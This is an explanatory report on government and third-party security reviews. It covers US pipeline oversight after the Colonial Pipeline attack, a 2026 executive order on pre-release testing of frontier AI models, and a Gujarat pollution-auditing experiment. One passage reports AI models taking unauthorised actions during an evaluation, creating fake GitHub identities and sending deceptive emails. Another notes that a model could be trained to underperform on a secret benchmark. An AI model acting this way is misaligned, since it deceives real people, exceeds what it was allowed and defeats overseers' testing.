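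*CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported on 1 September that CISA's regional staff would stop performing six other free reviews. CADE's *CISA retires six cybersecurity assessment programmes for critical infrastructure* lists them, including reviews of an operator's readiness for ransomware, handling of incidents and dependence on suppliers. Of the six, the supplier review most directly covered something a scan misses. CISA said the services overlapped, and now directs operators to a questionnaire based on its performance goals. Operators will have to answer it and interpret the results largely by themselves.

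CISA also has fewer people to carry out its remaining reviews. It lost about 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025. TechTarget reported that year that the number of field cybersecurity advisers had fallen from 164 to about 97. Bhakta (2026) notes in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the losses included members of the red teams, which simulate attacks. In September 2025, CISA's list of services offered critical infrastructure only "a limited number" of vulnerability assessments (CISA, 2025).

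According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, the White House announced in late November 2026 that CISA had hired more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. If they all arrive, CISA will have replaced roughly 600 of the more than 1,000 staff who left. New staff need security clearance, and about 250 prospective hires were waiting for it in September.

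The administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA's funding by around $700 million and eliminate about 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the agency is conducting a yearlong review of its capabilities. The list of free services may therefore change again.

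It is hard to judge how much operators lost when the six reviews ended. A security vendor's executive quoted in Alger's *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* pointed out that there are no public data on how many operators had used the reviews or what they had changed as a result. Five Democratic lawmakers have asked GAO to investigate which CISA programmes the staff cuts have affected, and how.

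## US pipeline security reviews before and after the Colonial Pipeline attack

Operators could refuse both the DHS site surveys and CISA's scans. Until May 2021, oil and gas pipeline companies could also refuse the security reviews offered by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS best known for screening airline passengers. That month, a criminal group's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a system that supplied 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, and TSA began to issue binding orders.

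TSA had the authority to write mandatory rules long before the attack. Jack Fox, who ran its pipeline programme from 2002 to 2016, thought persuasion worked faster than regulation, because if TSA wanted a company to do something differently, "we could have that change the next day with one phone call" (*Colonial hack exposed government's light touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity*, a Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes, 2021).

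### What the voluntary reviews examined

In a Corporate Security Review, TSA staff visited a pipeline company and asked up to 222 questions about its policies and procedures. In a Critical Facility Security Review, they inspected individual sites. Both reviews measured the company against TSA's voluntary guidelines and could lead to recommendations. GAO's two examples are holding yearly security drills and putting barbed wire on a main gate.

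In December 2018, TSA and CISA introduced the Validated Architecture Design Review, TSA's first detailed cybersecurity review for pipelines. *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (Proctor, 2021), congressional testimony by the TSA official responsible for surface transport, says the review covers both office computers and the systems that run the pipeline. Reviewers study a diagram of the network and analyse traffic from selected parts of it, so they do not rely only on the company's answers. The review was free, and the company did not have to follow the recommendations.

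### How many companies TSA reached

The table combines figures from GAO's May 2019 testimony to Congress. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents and exclude contractors.

| Fiscal year | Corporate reviews | Facility reviews | Pipeline security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 168 | 13 |
| 2011 | 16 | 65 | 13 |
| 2012 | 16 | 19 | 14 |
| 2013 | 7 | 38 | 14 |
| 2014 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| 2015 | 6 | 46 | 6 |
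| 2016 | 5 | 44 | 6 |
| 2017 | 8 | 70 | 6 |
| 2018 (to July) | 23 | 56 | 6 |

The facility figures for 2010 and 2011 come from an earlier type of inspection. TSA said corporate reviews fell between 2013 and 2015 because of a reorganisation and travel limits during federal budget cuts. According to Stars and Stripes, the reorganisation replaced pipeline specialists with analysts who covered several kinds of transport, and left Fox as the only member of his programme. Pipeline companies objected because their staff had to spend time teaching the analysts about pipelines, and TSA later went back to specialists.

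TSA concentrated on the 100 pipeline systems that carried the most fuel. Some companies own several of these systems, so 46 corporate reviews would have covered all 100. TSA carried out 19 from 2014 to 2017, and at that pace a full round would take nearly 10 years. In 2018 it wanted to return to each company every two or three years. It reached 23 reviews by July of that year with the same number of employees as in 2017, plus two contractors.

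TSA told GAO that no operator had ever declined a corporate or facility review. This is weak evidence that all operators would agree to one, because an agency that does five reviews a year can choose companies it expects to say yes.

Companies could also avoid a facility review by not identifying any of their sites as critical, because TSA inspected only the sites that companies had identified. For at least 34 of the top 100 systems, the operator had identified none. Three of the 10 operators GAO interviewed said some companies might be taking advantage of vague criteria. One criterion was whether damage to a site could "cause mass casualties", with no number specified. TSA officials replied that these companies had enough spare capacity to keep operating if they lost any one site, and that TSA had questioned them closely about this. Each explanation may be true of some companies, but GAO's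 figures don't show which explanation applies to which companies.

### What GAO criticised

GAO's December 2018 report also found that TSA could not show what its reviews had achieved. For more than five years, TSA had not recorded whether companies followed the recommendations from its corporate reviews. GAO had raised the same problem in 2010 in *Pipeline Security*. TSA then built databases to track what it recommended to companies, and GAO closed its recommendation in 2012. But TSA stopped entering the corporate review recommendations in 2014, when it had one person on the programme, and did not start again when staffing recovered.

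The ranking that TSA used to decide whom to review first was out of date too. TSA had last calculated it in 2014, using 2010 figures for how much fuel each system carried, and it included no measure of how vulnerable a company was to a cyberattack. Six of the 10 operators and three of the five industry associations that GAO interviewed doubted that TSA's reviewers knew enough to assess a company's cybersecurity. John Cusimano, of the consulting firm aeSolutions, told the Washington Post that it was "pretty easy" to get through one of TSA's cyber assessments. His firm works in industrial cybersecurity and may gain business if companies think poorly of free reviews, but the operators had no such motive.

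DHS accepted all 10 of GAO's recommendations. But it called the finding of "significant weaknesses" an "unfortunate mischaracterization" of a programme with real achievements, according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. The Natural Gas Council, a group of five trade associations, also defended the existing approach, arguing that flexible guidelines helped companies keep up with new threats, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls for reforms in TSA's pipeline security program* (2018). When GAO testified in May 2019, TSA had reported progress on several recommendations and promised more that year. In April 2021, TSA was still revising its criteria for critical facilities.

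### What Colonial postponed

Colonial and TSA first discussed a design review in 2020, and at the end of March 2021 they tentatively considered a date in mid-May. The attack came on 7 May, and they discussed the review again afterwards. At a House hearing on 9 June, Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman said the contacts dated back to March 2020 and that, according to her information, Colonial had turned down even a virtual assessment, CyberScoop reported. Government Technology's *US House Interrogates Colonial Pipeline CEO Joseph Blount* reports that TSA had been offering a virtual design review since at least July 2020.

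Blount, the chief executive, denied that Colonial had refused any review. He said it had put off a facility review because its offices were closed during the pandemic, and the design review because it was moving to a new headquarters. The company's spokesman had given both the move and the lockdown as reasons for delaying the design review in 2020. Watson Coleman told Blount that "delaying these assessments for so long amounts to declining them".

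The pandemic is the weaker of the two reasons, at least for the design review, since TSA could do it remotely and had completed 23 of these reviews in 2021 by the end of May. The move is a more plausible reason, because a company may not want outsiders to examine a network it is about to rearrange, but a large company nearly always has some project that makes next year look more convenient. Because the reviews were voluntary, TSA could not insist on a date, and it did not count postponements as refusals when it said that nobody had declined.

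Colonial also said it had hired four independent firms over four years to assess its cybersecurity risks, and had raised its spending on information technology by about half since 2017. In E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber 'best practices.' It was still hacked*, the company added that it had taken part in TSA-led "annual interview assessments" that covered its cybersecurity controls, and in a virtual assessment by the federal pipeline safety agency in 2020. The annual assessments were probably less formal than corporate reviews, since TSA carried out no corporate reviews in 2014 and only a handful in each of the next three years. The reports by the four private firms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the firms missed important weaknesses or Colonial left them unrepaired.

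Nobody knows whether a TSA review would have prevented the attack. Thompson (2021), in *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline*, told the House committee he chaired that the intruders reportedly entered through a remote-access account that was no longer in use. Reviewers examining the network's design might or might not have noticed the account. The mid-May date would have been too late, because investigators found signs of the intruders dating from 29 April, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A review in 2020 could have prevented the attack only if the reviewers had found the weakness, reported it promptly and persuaded Colonial to act.

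Colonial scheduled a design review for July 2021, but Blount saw limits to what government reviewers could add. When lawmakers suggested that CISA should help directly on Colonial's network, he said the company already had three private firms working there and would gain little from a fourth. He thought CISA's help was better suited to companies that could not afford good private specialists. DHS's advisers had rated free service as one of the best incentives for operators to accept a site survey, but it may be a weak incentive for a large company that can pay for its own security.

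### From advice to binding orders

TSA issued its first security directive in May 2021, for operators of critical pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities. Each operator had to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to CISA and compare its defences with the cybersecurity measures in TSA's guidelines. It then had to identify any gaps, plan how to close them and send the results to TSA.

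The new duty required companies to assess themselves, so it was not an outside audit. TSA gained information from companies that might have postponed a visit, but it had to rely on what they reported. A voluntary design review, in which outsiders examined network traffic, could produce stronger evidence about a single company than this compulsory self-assessment.

A second directive required operators to adopt specific protective measures. TSA later revised it to specify results instead, a change that PubKGroup's *TSA Transitions To Results-Based Approach in Revised Pipeline Cybersecurity Directive* attributes to industry feedback. A further update kept this approach and required companies to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans each year, according to SecurityWeek. Jason Christopher of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, welcomed the freedom it gave companies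 to use standards they already followed. Dragos was one of the three firms that Colonial hired after the attack, so it knows the industry well but also sells to it.

The freedom to choose safeguards also makes compliance harder to judge, as it would in an SL3 audit that accepted substitutes.

TSA has kept renewing these emergency directives. PRIA's *TSA Extends Pipeline Security Rules for Another Year* (2025) summarises a notice extending the pipeline directives through 2025. In November 2024, GAO counted five pipeline and railway directives that TSA had issued, revised and extended, while the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) counts more than twenty. The larger count probably includes each new version as a separate directive.

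### The permanent rule

TSA (2024) announced a proposed permanent rule on 6 November 2024 that would end the need for repeated renewals. The proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, covers pipelines, railways and, with lighter requirements, long-distance bus companies. Roughly 293 operators would have to comply, 115 of them in the pipeline sector.

Under the proposal, each higher-risk pipeline and rail operator would need TSA's approval for a cyber risk management programme. The operator would have to evaluate its defences every year, name a person responsible for improving them, follow a schedule of assessments and report the results annually. Any third-party assessors would have to be independent. TSA could impose civil penalties or withhold its approval of a plan. The proposal is closer to a legally required audit than the first directive was, although operators would still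 do much of the evaluation themselves.

TSA estimates the cost at $2.14 billion over 10 years. That is just under $1 million a year for each operator, excluding the 71 bus companies, which would mainly have to report incidents.

Public comment on the proposed rule closed in February 2025, and in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that TSA had not finalized it. It said the Trump administration's order to reduce regulatory burdens could delay the rule or change its scope. More than five years after the attack, the binding requirements still came from directives that TSA had issued under emergency powers.

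### Did compulsion make pipelines safer?

There appear to be no public figures on how many operators have complied with the directives, or how many of their reported gaps they have closed. There is also little data from before the attack for comparison. The Congressional Research Service says TSA did not track who had adopted its voluntary guidelines. GAO found a database with average compliance figures for companies reviewed in 2016 and 2017, but the database omitted the companies' names and most of their answers, and GAO judged that TSA's programme data was not reliable enough.

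Under the voluntary system, Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the East Coast's fuel, could put off a cybersecurity review for about a year without penalty. After May 2021, operators of critical pipelines had to assess their defences and report to TSA. It is hard to tell whether these requirements improved their defences, because several other things changed at about the same time.

TSA had begun to expand its pipeline security programme before the attack. Proctor testified that pipeline security positions rose from six to 34 after a reorganisation in October 2019, although TSA was still hiring for some of them in June 2021. TSA and CISA expected to complete 52 design reviews by the end of that fiscal year, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing transcript. These reviews were still voluntary, so the programme was growing before mandatory requirements could have had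 much effect on it.

The attack itself also gave every pipeline company a reason to spend more on security. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021) reports that Blount told senators in June 2021 that he was open to mandatory standards. Executives at other companies may have quickly approved measures that their security managers had requested for years. If pipelines are now harder to break into, fear of a similar attack could account for part of the change.

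A fairer test would compare operators just above the threshold for being considered critical with similar operators just below it. The publicity affected both groups, but the directives applied only to the first. More than 3,000 companies operate American pipelines, so there may be enough near the threshold for a rough comparison. TSA would need to have the same outside reviewers examine both groups, because companies not covered by the directives do not have to submit an assessment. Some of those companies would probably ask to postpone the visit.

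## Government reviews offered to AI companies

American AI developers can still refuse a government review, as pipeline companies could before May 2021. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. The agencies would test the models' capabilities, but the order does not provide for any check of how well developers protect the weights.

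### What the order provides for

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the scheme. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and also helps defend the government's most sensitive networks.

The agencies had to create a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

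In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so the government could see it well over a month before ordinary customers. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had wanted 14.

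The early access is meant to give defenders time. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. If a hospital's software supplier learns of such flaws a month before criminals can use the same model, it has a chance to fix them.

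The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security argues that, even without this clause, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. But the clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

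The government used one of those powers within two weeks, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic's frontier models were shut down for 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). PYMNTS reported that the administration then pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. That restriction lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy.

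After these events, a developer could reasonably doubt that it could refuse a review without consequences. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". DHS's site surveys also depended on goodwill, but DHS had little power over most of the operators it approached.

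### What has leaked about the framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the early-August deadline, but it did not publish it. The main account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which quotes unnamed people briefed on meetings on 4 August. They said the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would carry out the reviews, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

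During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios does not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the phrase to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework would briefly impose something like RAND's limits on who may use the weights. If the phrase means government employees, the restriction would only reduce the risk that a reviewer leaks the model.

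### Who takes part

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those at the August briefing, and Nolan adds Google. The table shows this involvement alongside the testing agreements some companies have signed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST. A dash means none of these reports names the company.

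| Company | Commented on the draft | Attended the August briefing | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2024, since renegotiated |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google | Yes | Yes | May 2026 (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | – | Yes | May 2026 |
| xAI | – | – | May 2026 |
| Meta | – | Yes | – |
| Nvidia | – | Yes | – |

Nolan reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, but the government chose whom to invite, so this is weak evidence that other companies would agree. TSA's claim that no pipeline operator had ever declined a review had the same weakness. A company that agrees to the framework can also withhold a particular model later, or submit it too late for the reviewers to learn much.

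Little information about submissions is public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Before the framework existed, Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, according to Forlini. The order does not require companies to disclose that they took part or what the reviewers found, so outsiders cannot tell how many eligible models the government has seen.

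### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The newer agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI cover pre-release evaluations and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that they also allow testing after release and that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

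By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the assessments focus on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons risks. The article claims that every major American frontier developer now participates, but the five it counts do not include Meta.

CAISI has since become weaker as an outside check. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If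 a continuous audit of one company costs several million dollars a year, as Brundage and colleagues estimate for the upper assurance levels, that budget would pay for only two or three such audits.

### Do governments also review developers' own security?

The order's opening section lists protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries" among its aims. The later sections cover defending federal networks, helping critical infrastructure, repairing software flaws and testing models, but do not establish a review of developers to serve that aim. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The frontier-model provisions cover measuring how dangerous a model would be in an attack, but leave protecting the model to its developer.

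Government access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements. These are conditions on the government's access to the model, though they could be mistaken for the headings of a security audit. They could require an agency to vet the people who test the model, but they do not require anyone to check whether the developer left another copy on a poorly protected machine before the review started.

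The CAISI agreements also centre on models, although Digital Policy Alert says they include research on "AI security", a term broad enough to cover protecting weights. But the agreements, as described, do not commit a company to letting anyone inspect its servers, read its access lists or question its staff.

Forlini's account of the June dispute may describe an exception. She writes that the government worked with Anthropic to "fortify security" before Mythos 5 and Fable 5 became available again. This might mean officials examined how Anthropic protects the weights. It could equally mean Anthropic made the models harder to misuse, which would fit the worry about the models' ability to break into computers.

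Outside these schemes, agencies may also review developers. A developer could ask CISA to scan its public systems, with the limits described earlier. An intelligence agency that helped a company resist foreign spies would have good reason not to announce it, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such help exists. However, customers and insurers cannot rely on help that has not been disclosed.

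Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol don't show who at either company can copy the weights. Nolan reports that in July the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while evaluating the two models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards.

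The American framework reportedly covers closed models with the most advanced and dangerous capabilities, which are also the models whose weights most need protection. Although the order does not provide for it, the government could also use the classified test to decide which developers to offer a review of their defences. It could make the offer when the NSA's director finds that a model crosses the threshold, since that finding establishes that a thief would gain dangerous capabilities.

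### Secrecy and its critics

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that officials did not have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified. A column in Semafor gives a better reason for secrecy, arguing that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new capabilities for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the public is not being denied a reliable safety test.

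Secrecy also protects the test. A developer that knew the exact tasks in the benchmark could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. A foreign government could learn from the same tasks which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most.

These arguments justify hiding the test questions much more than they justify hiding the rules of the process. De Mooy, who accepts that reviews before release are reasonable in principle, points to export controls. For decades the government published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability above which developers should expect a review. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), senators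 have asked which agencies will decide, whether independent experts will take part and how a developer can appeal. The government could answer these questions without helping anyone cheat on the test.

Smaller developers object on more commercial grounds. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies not invited to the August meetings still did not know what the framework contained. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large firms that have read the rules. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved".

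A company trying to catch up can also benefit from being left out, because it avoids a possible delay. It is hard to tell which effect is larger when the government does not publish which models it has reviewed. If companies start to advertise that they took part, smaller developers will have more reason to worry.

Secrecy can also cause problems inside participating companies. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at AI developers have no security clearance, so the researchers training a model may not know whether it is close to the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected on behalf of the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The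 Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it would stop companies from sharing models with other governments.

Some in the industry support the arrangement. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomes a voluntary approach that prioritizes repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. She was responding to the order in June, before anyone knew the framework would stay secret.

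### What a government could bring to a security review

A private auditor mostly knows about attacks that somebody has discovered and described. Many of the best state operations never become public, as RAND's experts said, so an auditor who plans tests from public reports may prepare the company for the wrong attacker. An intelligence agency might know about some of these secret operations because it has broken into the attacker's systems or recruited someone who works for the attacker.

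Suppose an agency learns that a foreign service has entered several technology firms through a company that maintains their cooling equipment. A government team would check the AI developer's maintenance connection first, while a commercial penetration tester might spend the whole contract on phishing emails and the staff login page. The government team could also search the developer's logs for addresses and file names that the foreign service used elsewhere, and perhaps find that the intruders were already inside. The agency might also know that a recruiter contacting the developer's engineers works for that service.

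This advantage is greatest against states and smallest against ordinary criminals, whose methods private firms see every week. Private firms also don't need classified intelligence to find basic failures, such as a former employee's account that still works. It would be sensible for commercial auditors to check most of the SL3 controls and for government specialists to test defences against the attacks that distinguish SL4 and SL5. At those higher levels, the government could also help vet staff, which the SL5 Task Force thinks companies may need.

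Agencies have reasons to withhold what they know. An overly specific warning can reveal the source of the intelligence, and few people at the company may have the clearance to receive it. The agency might have to advise the developer to disconnect a supplier without explaining why, and an engineer weighing that advice against a release deadline would want to know how strong the evidence is. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. It may prefer to keep a software flaw secret for its own use, even when the flaw exposes a developer's weights.

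Classified findings are also difficult to use as an audit conclusion, since an insurer cannot rely on a report it is not allowed to read. De Mooy's division between public thresholds and secret methods might help. The government could state that a company met a published standard, such as RAND's SL3, on a certain date, while keeping the test's attack methods secret.

### What a company risks by letting the government in

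A hired auditor who finds a serious weakness can only report it, but the government may be able to stop the company from selling its product, as Anthropic learned in June. A developer that expects a bad result therefore has a reason to hire a private firm first and invite the government only after fixing the problems.

Political disputes make this worse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". The dispute did not arise from a security review. But Anthropic had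 a testing agreement with CAISI, another part of the government, throughout the dispute, and this cooperation evidently gave it little protection.

A company also has to trust the individual reviewers. In April the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. Such a body is hard to staff because the people who understand these systems best have usually worked for one of the firms under review. DHS could offer the operators it surveyed a law governing disclosure, whereas the order provides only for "appropriate" nondisclosure requirements.

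A 30-day review can also cost money. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for it. If the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the open ones, a 30-day delay uses up at least 8 percent of that lead. The loss is smaller if the company can run the review alongside its own final tests.

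The review may even make the weights easier to steal. The order requires only that the developer give "access", which could mean a connection to the developer's own servers. If the government stores a copy instead, a thief has another place to attack. As an invented example, suppose each place that holds the weights has a 5 percent chance of being robbed in a year, and that the chances are independent. A government copy that exists for 30 days raises the yearly risk of theft to

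1 − 0.95 × 0.95^(30/365) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percent. If the government keeps the copy for the whole year, the risk rises to 9.75 percent. A government network may be safer than the developer's, which would make the increase smaller, but most of the extra risk still comes from keeping the copy after the review is over. A developer that agrees to hand over a copy should therefore ask for a deletion date and a way to confirm that the deletion took place. It should be especially careful with a version whose safeguards it has removed for the testers, since a thief who took that one could misuse it immediately.

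## Auditors chosen and paid by the firm they audit: the Gujarat experiment and DigiNotar

A company that fears what a government might do with a bad result can hire a private auditor instead. The company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run there with the state regulator.

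### Pollution audits before the experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. To limit the conflict of interest, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for a false report.

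The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system still produced unreliable information. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about $480 for an audit, and some people said a report could be bought for $200. Taking and analysing the samples properly cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them as little more than a formality.

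### What the experiment changed and found

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the ordinary arrangement as controls.

Each plant in the treatment group had to accept an auditor picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, regardless of the findings. The fee covered the work and a modest profit. Technicians from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat but not the dates. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeats earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

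Near the end of the second year, the technicians also repeated readings at some control plants, without warning the auditors that they might. The table shows roughly what share of readings fell within the legal limits, based on the paper's estimates.

| Arrangement | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% |

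Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent. For fine-particle air pollution, 73 percent of the ordinary auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Under the reform, 39 percent of auditors' readings for this pollutant still fell in that range, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings, so some false reporting continued.

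Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the treatment group than at the others. The improvement therefore did not come from honest auditors choosing to join the new system.

The treatment plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

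Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the regulator's penalties. A plant that exceeded a limit by less than half got a closure warning or lost its electricity in under 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for plants at over 10 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. An accurate security audit would probably have the same weakness if nobody acted on its findings.

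### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment did not measure the separate effects of random assignment, the central pool, the flat fee and the repeat measurements, because every treatment plant got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would do little alone. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. With repeat checks but no assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the sampling would have a reason to skip it.

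The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at treatment plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the evidence is weaker than for the main results, because the researchers did not randomise who got the bonus and something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that repeat checks had their own effect, as auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at control plants, where they had not expected checks.

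The researchers concluded that better incentives can lead third-party auditors to tell the truth. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and they believed the underlying problem existed in all of them. But they warned that the results might not carry over to other sectors, and that the people repeating the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

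*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on audits of AI systems, uses the experiment to argue that companies should ideally neither select nor pay their auditors. It describes the central pool as funding distributed by the government, but Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the study. The experiment therefore did not test whether a government or an industry would keep funding such a pool for years.

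### Repeating a security finding

A technician can return to a chimney a week later and repeat the auditor's measurement. Emissions vary, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are too low at plant after plant is probably cheating or incompetent.

Some security findings can be checked in the same way. A second examiner can export the access list again or try again to move a decoy file. But the company may have changed its systems since the audit, so a fault the second examiner finds may not have existed when the auditor looked. The auditor would need to keep dated copies of the permissions and alert rules for someone else to examine. These copies do not help with judgements, such as whether an insider threat programme is good enough. Honest assessors may disagree about that, and until researchers know how often they do, a disagreement is poor evidence that the auditor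 was lenient.

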